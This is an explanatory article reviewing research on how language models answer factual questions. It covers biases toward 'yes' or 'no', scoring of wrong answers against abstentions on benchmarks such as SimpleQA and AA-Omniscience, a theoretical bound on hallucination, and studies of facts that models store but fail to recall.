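Subtracting the two-option result helps because a wrong answer should lead to the same rejections in both forms. If a wrong answer adds 0.5 to each Δ, the subtraction cancels it. The problem doesn't arise when a model has no answer, because there is then no answer for the false item to differ from. The scores are largest on those questions.

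But the score measures only how much more a model leans towards "no" in the yes/no form than in the two-option form, so it misses any tendency to deny that appears equally in both. A model that rejected every claim in both forms would have a Δ of 1 each time and a score of 0, even though it denied every true fact. The score can also be positive when a model doesn't lean towards "no". On questions to which GPT-4o had the right answer, its Δ in the yes/no form was only 0.002. Its score was 0.05 because it leaned slightly towards the affirmative statement in the two-option form.

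The two forms differ in more than the word "no", because the two-option form also spells out the alternative. Song and colleagues therefore tried a version that kept the original question and offered "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". In most cases this lowered Δ for every model except Mistral, so having to write the word "no" seems to matter for the other three.

It is harder to rule out sensible guessing. A model with no idea where a director comes from would be right to doubt any particular country, since most countries are wrong, and nothing in the prompt says that half the items are true. This guess would cancel out if the two options were a statement and its negation, but not if they were two rival countries. Song and colleagues describe the options for the open questions so briefly that either is possible. The ready-made yes-or-no questions avoid the problem, and when Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o had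 no answer to those in BoolQ, their scores still ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. (That set had no more than 50 items of each kind for such questions, so the exact figures are unreliable.)

The sorting also has a weakness, because the models reasoned step by step when Song and colleagues sorted the questions but had to answer at once in the basic test. Many of the questions combine several facts, so a model could reach the right answer by reasoning and then deny it in the basic test because it couldn't combine the facts in a single step.

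### Do models disagree, or just say "no"?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The answers depend on the supplied text rather than on recall, but the method can also be applied to recall questions.

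Braun asked each question in several ways. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void". Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, except for Llama 3.3 70B on the "disagree" wording.

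His counts don't support this. For the "disagree" wording, he compares how often the model answered "no" with how often it chose "void" in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid. A better check is to add up the percentages of "no" answers to the two opposite questions. A consistent model answers "no" to exactly one of them, so the total should be 100%. A bias towards "no" would push it higher.

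| Model (English questions) | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% |

GPT-4o shows almost no lean, and the other four fall well short of 100%. Those four may lean towards "yes", or they may sometimes have misread "disagree" as "agree".

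All five models rejected the first option more often in the yes/no form of the English questions than in the neutral form. GPT-4o chose that option for 63% of the questions in the neutral form, but said "yes" to it for only 37% in the yes/no form. The drop could reflect a reluctance to say "yes". But Braun always put the same option first in the neutral form, so the drop could equally reflect a preference for whichever option comes first.

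Tests on other material don't point to a universal habit either. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that most of the models tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice changed when the question was reversed. The paper compares models with and without fine-tuning and traces the lean to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models on general knowledge and found that a lean towards "yes" or "no" was common but varied greatly between models.

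### Separating the word from the verdict

A lean towards "no" could be a bias towards the word itself, towards its position in the prompt, or towards rejecting whatever is proposed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these biases in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test uses moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers, so its results don't measure factual errors. But it is the most careful design available and could work just as well for facts.

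Huang asks a model whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it, listing "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. A consistent model reverses its answer between "approve" and "oppose". Comparing the two orders shows how much of any inconsistency comes from position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, on a scale where −1 means always answering "no". Huang attributes −0.70 of this to a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 to a bias toward the option listed last.

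To isolate the verdict, Huang then replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varies which label means which. Sonnet 4.5's lean almost disappeared. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, had shown almost no lean with "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. In a factual test, a lean like that might appear as false acceptance, and the negative bias score would largely fail to capture it because it could affect both forms being compared.

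Huang also asked each model to rate the two courses of action on a numerical scale. The inconsistencies were largest in dilemmas where the ratings were nearly equal and disappeared where the model had a clear preference. Song and colleagues' largest scores likewise came from questions the models couldn't answer. A test of only famous facts may therefore show hardly any lean toward one answer, even in a model with a strong habit of giving it.

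Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero here, whereas chain-of-thought prompting usually raised the scores of the older models in Song and colleagues' study. The models and tasks are too different to say why the effects differed.

### A control procedure

The most useful control is reversed wording. Ask whether Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and in a separate conversation whether he was born outside Hawaii. Ask each question many times and record how often the model says "yes". Adapting Huang's calculation to a fact gives two numbers:

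belief = share of "yes" to the fact − share of "yes" to its reverse

lean = share of "yes" to the fact + share of "yes" to its reverse − 1

The following models are imaginary.

| Imaginary model | "Yes" to "in Hawaii?" | "Yes" to "outside Hawaii?" | Belief | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the fact to be true | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Holds the fact to be false | 5% | 95% | −0.90 | 0 |
| Has no idea and says "no" | 5% | 5% | 0 | −0.90 |
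| Has the fact but often says "no" | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | −0.60 |

An ordinary true-or-false test includes only the first question. It would record a 95% denial rate both for the model that treats the fact as false and for the one that has no information about it. It would also record a 60% denial rate for a model that has learned the fact and never affirms its opposite.

The reversed question must be simple and mean the exact opposite of the original. "Was he born outside Hawaii?" is safer than "Do you disagree that he was born in Hawaii?", which the model may misread.

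The other controls narrow down where the lean comes from:

1. Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Offer "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Obama was born outside Hawaii" as A and B, and swap the letters in half the prompts. If the lean disappears, it belonged to the words.
2. Shuffle the order of the options separately from the letters. Otherwise a preference for the first option looks like a preference for A.
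3. Ask every question both with and without a "don't know" option, and count which answers change. If the model withdraws most of its noes and keeps its yeses, many of the noes were probably guesses. Report the correct answers it withdraws too.
4. Include invented people and places. The model can't have learned where a made-up person was born, so its replies show what it does when it has nothing to recall (though an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar may also affect them).

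Saying "no" to both wordings is defensible when the person is invented, so the tester should also include real but very obscure people, who must have been born either in Hawaii or outside it. A model that guesses sensibly will say "no" to Hawaii and "yes" to outside Hawaii, while a model with a habit of saying "no" will say it to both.

A denial is good evidence that a model holds a fact to be false only if the model also affirms the reverse, still does so when the answer options have neutral labels and appear in either order, and keeps its answer when "don't know" is an option.

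## Errors when the model must produce the fact itself

An open question gives the model no statement to accept or reject, so a tendency to say "yes" or "no" doesn't affect its answers. But a model that is unsure can either guess or decline to answer, and how often it guesses can affect its error rate as much as what it has learned.

### Right, wrong or not attempted

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) established the usual way to grade open-ended questions. Its test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions, each kept only if two people independently arrived at the same answer. A language model compares each reply with that answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

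For one question, which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk counts as incorrect, because a reply must not contradict the reference answer, even if the model hedges. "I don't know" and advice to look on the internet both count as not attempted.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The new version also gave about half of the numerical answers an acceptable range. The old grader marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, when the reference answer was 8,282. The new grader accepts that answer, so some of the errors that looked like inventions in older results were near misses.

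An open question can also produce something close to a denial. If a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a grader following the instructions would mark the reply that he has no children as incorrect, and the reply that the model can't find any information as not attempted. A published rate of wrong answers may therefore include a few denials among the inventions.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

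The table shows six of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested without search. All six are from 2025 and well behind current systems. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and attempt rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT 5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 46.2% |
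| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT 5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 87.9% |

GPT 5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both answered 102 of the 1,000 questions correctly. But Nano gave 320 wrong answers and declined to answer 578 questions, while Flash Lite gave 738 wrong answers and declined only 160.

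The two error rates in the table can also rank models in opposite orders. GPT 5 was wrong on 44% of all questions and GPT 5 Mini on only 23%, but among the questions each model attempted, GPT 5 was wrong 46% of the time and Mini 57%. The rate among attempts helps a person decide whether to believe a given answer, while the rate among all questions is more useful for estimating how many falsehoods a model will produce over thousands of questions.

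To get a single score, Wei and colleagues combine accuracy with the share of attempts that are right. With *n* questions, *m* attempts and *c* right answers, the result is:

F-score = 2*c* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

They point out that this score rewards guessing. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT 5 Mini's F-score was 24.6%, so any guess with more than about a 12% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

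A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the penalty. If a wrong answer costs one point and a right answer earns one, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 by 11.7 to 2.9 per hundred questions. If a wrong answer costs three points, so that guessing pays only above 75% confidence, Gemini scores −75.5 and Claude −29.7. (A model that declined every question would beat both.)

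### Telling the model that it may abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deducts one point for a wrong answer. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its instructions tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. A fourth grade, partly correct, is for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough.

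Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which uses a third denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The next table shows results from the test's launch in November 2025. The two middle columns and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the other published figures.

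| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 invented answers to about ten more questions in every hundred. Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but about 58% of its answers that were clearly right or wrong were wrong, compared with 50% for Grok 4. A model can have a low hallucination rate on this definition because it usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, even if the answers it does give are unreliable.

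The main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest of 36 models, at 4.8 out of 100, and only two others scored above zero. Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 despite answering far fewer questions correctly. Among models with published sizes, larger ones got more answers right but were not consistently less likely to invent an answer when they lacked the right one. This suggests that storing more facts and withholding guesses are separate abilities.

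GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, which might have helped or hurt its result. Abstention rates from this test aren't comparable with those from SimpleQA, because this test's instructions encourage abstention.

### Hard questions and ordinary facts

The designers of these tests chose questions that models tend to get wrong. A question was included in SimpleQA only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was incorrect. Haas and colleagues dropped questions that three leading models all got right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions that reflect what many users ask and that Wikipedia can answer, so the models probably saw the facts in training. But its designers also kept only the challenging ones. The error rates from such tests are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often a model gets an ordinary fact wrong.

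*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests facts that are closer to ordinary ones. The FactNet dataset links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. In one experiment, the researchers asked two models open questions about 2,000 of these facts, spread across types of property and three tiers of languages. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

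| Model | English | Second tier of languages | Third tier of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

Both models, from 2024, declined fewer than 3% of the questions, so almost every failure was a wrong answer. GPT-4o also almost never declined on SimpleQA, where Wei and colleagues found it wrong 60.8% of the time. GPT-4o's error rates of 22% and 61% differ largely because of the choice of questions.

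Wrong answers were more common in the lower language tiers, which have less Wikipedia text to learn from. This fits the Korean results for Llama 3.1 8B, which became much worse at telling true statements from false ones. But the sample also varied by tier, so the facts in the lower tiers may have been more obscure, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of having less text.

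In English, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of facts about time, 31.7% of facts about relationships, 16.5% of quantities and 12.8% of geographic facts. Part of this difference may come from guessing, since a model is much more likely to guess correctly which country a river runs through than to guess a date. The samples are also small. If the 2,000 facts were spread evenly over three tiers and four types, each rate would rest on about 170 questions and be uncertain by five to seven points. The gap between time and geography is too large to be explained by that uncertainty, but the gap between time and relationships is not.

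### Questions with several right answers, or none

When a question has several right answers, as in KAMEL, a reply can both omit some of them, which lowers recall, and include invented ones, which lowers precision. If recall is lower than precision, the model has omitted more answers than it has invented.

Omitting a fact is different from denying it. A model that leaves Spanish off a list of the languages someone speaks might still answer "yes" if asked whether that person speaks Spanish.

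*Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system built around GPT-3, a 2020 model, for LM-KBC, a competition to fill in Wikidata-style facts from a language model. The test covered 12 relations, and the correct answer could be a list of any length. On average, a person had 7.4 professions and a state bordered 5.6 others. For both relations, the system omitted more correct answers than it invented false ones, with precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.53 for professions, and 0.59 and 0.41 for bordering states.

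For some questions, the correct answer was an empty list. Fiji has no land borders, for example, so any neighbour the model names is an invention. But an empty list is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the country has no neighbours or that the model failed to produce any. Alivanistos and colleagues tried letting GPT-3 write "None" instead of leaving the list empty. For a company's parent organisation, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.77 and recall from 0.60 to 0.78. For a person's place of death, which is empty if the person is alive, both fell from 0.82 to 0.78. They suggest that the "None" option made GPT-3 more likely to leave out answers it was unsure of. If so, "None" is partly an abstention, although it is scored as a claim.

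When the researchers wrote the question as a triple instead of an ordinary sentence, the model invented less but recalled no more. Average precision rose from 0.66 to 0.71, while recall stayed at 0.66.

They then used GPT-3 to check its own answers. The system rewrote each answer as a statement, such as "Niger neighbours Libya", prompted GPT-3 to classify it as true or false, and deleted the answer if it was classified as false. On the development data, 60.8% of the deleted answers were absent from the reference list. The other 39.2% were on the list, so GPT-3's denials of true facts caused the system to omit them.

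The check therefore achieved little overall. On the final test, precision rose from 0.782 to 0.798 and recall fell from 0.701 to 0.690, which left the combined score slightly lower than before. This was after the researchers had restricted the check to the five relations where it had helped on the development data. (Some of the "correct" deletions may also have been true facts that the reference list lacked.)

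Names caused further apparent errors, because the scoring counts a right answer under an unlisted name as both an invention and an omission. When Alivanistos and colleagues looked up Wikidata's alternative names, precision and recall both rose by more than a point.

### Why next-word training leads to inventions

In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that next-word training itself leads models to invent falsehoods, even when every training text is true. They prove the inequality introduced earlier, that the rate of generated errors is at least twice the judge's misclassification rate, minus two correction terms. The proof is short and can be explained using birthdays as an example.

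With 364 wrong dates for each person, the judge's threshold is a probability of 1/364. The right date and "I don't know" are both valid replies, but the valid half of the judge's test here contains only right dates.

The judge accepts a wrong date only if the model gives that date in more than 1 in 364 of its answers about that person. In the judge's test, the 364 wrong dates are equally likely and together make up half of the cases, so each makes up 1 in 728. Each false acceptance therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of invention as to the judge's error rate.

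Denials lead to inventions less directly. Suppose the judge denies 40% of the right dates because the model gives each of them a probability of 1/364 or less. These dates make up 40% of the true text. A calibrated model gives low-probability replies about the same total probability as they have in the true text, so about 40% of its own replies must also be at or below the threshold. Very few of these can be right dates, since each right date below the threshold has such a low probability, so nearly all of them must be wrong. The judge's denials make up only 20% of its test, because right dates are half of the test, so the rate of wrong replies is again about twice the rate of errors on the test.

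The first correction term is the share of low-probability replies that valid answers can account for, here at most 2/364. The second, δ, is how miscalibrated the model is at the threshold. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small because, if it were large, the model could reduce its training loss just by rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

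### What the bound gives for two models

Two hypothetical models have each learned the birthdays of 60% of people and never abstain. For the other 40%, the first has learned nothing and gives every date the same probability. The second has learned, for each person, a 100-day period that contains the birthday, and it gives each of those days a probability of 1%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero.

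| Imaginary model | True dates the judge denies | False dates the judge accepts | Lower bound on inventions | Actual inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned nothing about the other 40% | 40% | 0% | 39.5% | 39.9% |
| Has learned a 100-day period | 0% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 39.6% |

The judge's misclassification rate for the first model is 20%. Doubling that rate and subtracting 2/364 gives a lower bound of 39.5%, just below the true figure. For the second model, the misclassification rate is 5.4%, and the lower bound is correct but far too low to be useful.

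The table also shows why the bound can't predict whether a model leans towards denial or false acceptance. Half the statements in the judge's test are true, so twice the misclassification rate equals the denial rate plus the false-acceptance rate, and these two rates enter the bound only as a sum. One judge's errors are all denials and the other's are all false acceptances, yet the two models invent dates almost equally often.

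Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate the bound from the training text alone, for facts that follow no pattern. They use the number of facts that appear exactly once as a guide to how many the model never saw. This relies on Alan Turing's idea that if many things in a sample turn up exactly once, many more probably haven't turned up at all. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from next-word training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

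The full theorem also subtracts a correction for chance, (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the correction is 1.5 points, and the minimum error rate rises to about 18%.

### Assumptions and objections

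The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that the questions in training and in use come from the same distribution. Real training text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this can only be expected to make things worse. The birthday version also assumes there is only one way to write each fact. For longer replies, such as biographies, the theory counts a text as one error whether it contains one false detail or twenty.

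Calibration is the most important assumption, because developers don't release models straight after next-word training. Suppose the first imaginary model said "I don't know" about the 40% of people whose birthdays it hadn't learned. It would make no errors. The judge would still deny those people's birthdays, but δ would rise to 0.40 and the bound would drop below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that chatbots must invent facts, and Kalai and colleagues describe inventions as inevitable only for models without further training.

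The theorem also tells us very little about true-or-false questions. With only one wrong answer available, the first correction term is at least 100%, and nothing remains of the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with *C* options and exactly one right answer:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × lowest possible misclassification rate

The last term is the best result possible with any model weights and any threshold. With two options, the factor of two becomes one.

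*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) builds on a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework has no standard of truth beyond the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing replies into valid ones and errors. It also adds questions and abstention to the framework.

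The theorem doesn't explain why models still invent facts after further training has taught them that they can abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the reward for guessing described earlier. Of ten popular tests they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The results of Haas and colleagues suggest that developers have considerable freedom in how often their models abstain, since o3 declined 0.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 66.1%. Differences in knowledge might explain some of that gap, but o4-mini declined only 3.5% even though it got fewer than a quarter of the questions right.

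## Whether the fact is missing or only out of reach

A language model may fail to name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, either because its weights don't contain the fact or because they contain it but the question doesn't bring it out. Calderon and colleagues call a missing fact an empty shelf and an unreachable one a lost key. More training text or a larger model may add missing facts, but unreachable ones call for better ways of using what the model already stores.

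A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it, so the researchers ask about each fact in several ways. If the model can produce the fact in some setting, it has probably stored it, and its failures elsewhere are failures of recall.

### How WikiProfile sorts facts

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion built WikiProfile, a test with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to filter out any with more than one possible answer. The researchers then checked 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43.

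One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Task | Questions | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The Wikipedia text, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | 1 | The text before that sentence, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
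| Direct question | 2 | A question about Love and Money's bassist, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question | 2 | A question about the band Paterson formed, in two wordings | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

A direct question asks for whatever comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for what comes earlier.

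Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. Each answered every question eight times with thinking, meaning that it wrote intermediate text before its answer, and eight times without. Another model graded the replies, about 4.5 million in all. The grade for a question is:

grade = correct replies ÷ (correct replies + incorrect replies)

A model passes a question if its answer is graded above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text. Thinking is always off for these two tasks, because a model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts. A model knows a fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The two definitions give five profiles.

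| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
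| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

### Many stored facts don't come out

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025 and since overtaken, encode 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, these figures fall to 11% and 12%. By these definitions, Gemini-3-Pro has about seven recall failures for every encoding failure, and GPT-5 has three.

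In the Gemma 3 family, recall improves a great deal with size when measured as a share of encoded facts. Recall failures fall from about 90% of those facts in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same family that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling what it stores. As a share of all facts, recall failures do rise, from 13% to 32%, but the smallest model encodes only 14% of the facts, so it has few stored facts that it could fail to recall.

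The effect of rarity also depends on how one measures it. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The gap in failure rates between rare and common facts is 5 percentage points for encoding and 21 for recall, which is why Calderon and colleagues describe rare facts as stored but hard to reach. In relative terms, though, rarity affects storage more. Rare facts have eleven times the rate of encoding failures (5.5% against 0.5%) but only 2.4 times the rate of direct recall failures. When Gemini-3-Pro gets a rare fact wrong, the usual reason by these definitions is still a failure of recall. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears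 in training text, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What the definitions build in

Encoding requires one success out of two and knowing requires four out of four, so some gap between them is inevitable. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the Wikipedia text, and the results were independent, it would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. That looks like a serious recall problem, even though the model does equally well in every setting.

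Real results for one fact are not independent, but requiring a model to pass all four questions still matters a great deal. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore passed both direct questions for roughly half of the encoded facts it fails to "know" without thinking. A model can reliably name Love and Money's bassist and still count as unable to access that fact.

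The choice of 0.5 as the pass mark matters less. Calderon and colleagues tried several others, and leading models still encoded nearly all the facts at a mark of 0.99.

Guessing is harder to rule out. The supplied text is about 100 words long, and a strong model might use it to guess a fact it never stored. Gemini had instructions to avoid answers the text reveals, and Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so the answers aren't obvious. But a larger model is a better guesser. The best control would be to run the same tasks on facts a model can't have seen in training.

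*LUMOS* (2026) compares facts that were in a model's training data with facts that weren't. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, signs of unexpressed knowledge appeared consistently for seen facts but not for unseen ones. The models could also recognise rarely seen facts in multiple-choice questions without producing them reliably. This supports the idea that some facts are stored but out of reach, though the comparison relies on how conditions rank on different measures, so it gives little information about the size of the gap.

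*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model a much smaller hint than a paragraph, only the first token of the right answer, and leaves it to produce the rest. As a control, it tries wrong first tokens that begin answers of the same type and are equally probable beforehand. If only the right token leads to its answer, the model has probably stored more than a general idea of what such answers look like.

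The choice of facts in WikiProfile also raises the encoding rate. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia because developers are likely to train models on it, so the encoding rate of 95% to 98% applies to fairly prominent encyclopedic facts. It could be much lower for local news or product manuals.

### The reversal curse

Reverse questions account for many of WikiProfile's recall failures. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original experiment, which used invented celebrities. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and the description first for others. When the prompt reversed the order, the trained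 model was no more likely to produce the right words than random ones.

That looks like a missing fact, since even a weak link from the description to the name should have given the right name some advantage. The WikiProfile results suggest otherwise. Twelve of the 13 models tested recalled fewer encoded facts from reverse questions than from direct ones, but in multiple-choice form the reverse questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a recall problem, because the models can recognise an answer they can't produce.

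This doesn't show that the models store the link in both directions. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so a model can start from "Love and Money" and follow the link from the band to its bassist, without needing a link from the bassist to the band. The model may also be able to rule out one wrong option, Friends Again, because the question names it as the other musicians' former band.

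The two studies also tested different kinds of fact. The facts about invented celebrities appeared in only one order, whereas a real fact may appear in many texts and in both orders. WikiProfile therefore can't show what a model stores when it sees a fact in only one order. But its results suggest that a wrong answer to a reverse question is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact altogether.

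A true-or-false statement also names both the subject and the object. A model that invents an answer when asked which band Paterson formed might therefore still accept the statement that he formed Love and Money. If so, models would invent answers to reverse questions without denying the matching true statements, but WikiProfile has no true-or-false questions that could confirm this.

### Answers that a model can rank but not produce

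Another way to look for stored facts is to supply possible answers and see how the model scores them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it hadn't come up. They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

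knowledge of a fact = right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all right–wrong pairs

Some of the scores use only the model's output, such as its probability of writing the answer, or its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge. On average, the probe's result was 40% higher than the best output-based one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

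In their example, Gemma has to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. These are four of the six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
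| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Gemma usually invents the answer "BMW" when asked the open question. When it is asked about each candidate separately, it nearly always accepts all four, which makes two false acceptances and no denials. Only the probe ranks both right answers above the wrong ones. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows how a model can store a fact that neither kind of question reliably brings out.

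For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Counting only cases where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2% of all questions. Some of these successes may be luck. If a model had produced only three different wrong answers, a random score would rank the right one first a quarter of the time. For the other five in six, the probe's ranking gives no evidence of full knowledge, so many of those facts may be missing.

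The probability that a model assigned to "True" when judging a supplied answer did better than the other output-based scores for every model and every relation. Models can therefore show knowledge when judging an answer that they don't show when writing one, so a model that invents an answer to an open question wouldn't necessarily deny the right one.

### How thinking helps and harms recall

Thinking can help a model recall some of these facts without anyone supplying candidates. In WikiProfile, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that thinking-trained models had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions don't require a chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

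They also report that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones. But the models also had more failures to recover on rare facts and reverse questions. Thinking recovered about 55% of Gemini-3-Pro's failures on rare facts and 73% on popular ones. For GPT-5, it recovered similar shares of the failures on reverse and direct questions.

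Gemma 3 has no special training in thinking. When prompted to reason step by step, most of its models became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it consistently. WikiProfile's profiles do not fully show these losses, because a fact that a model recalls only without thinking still counts as direct recall.

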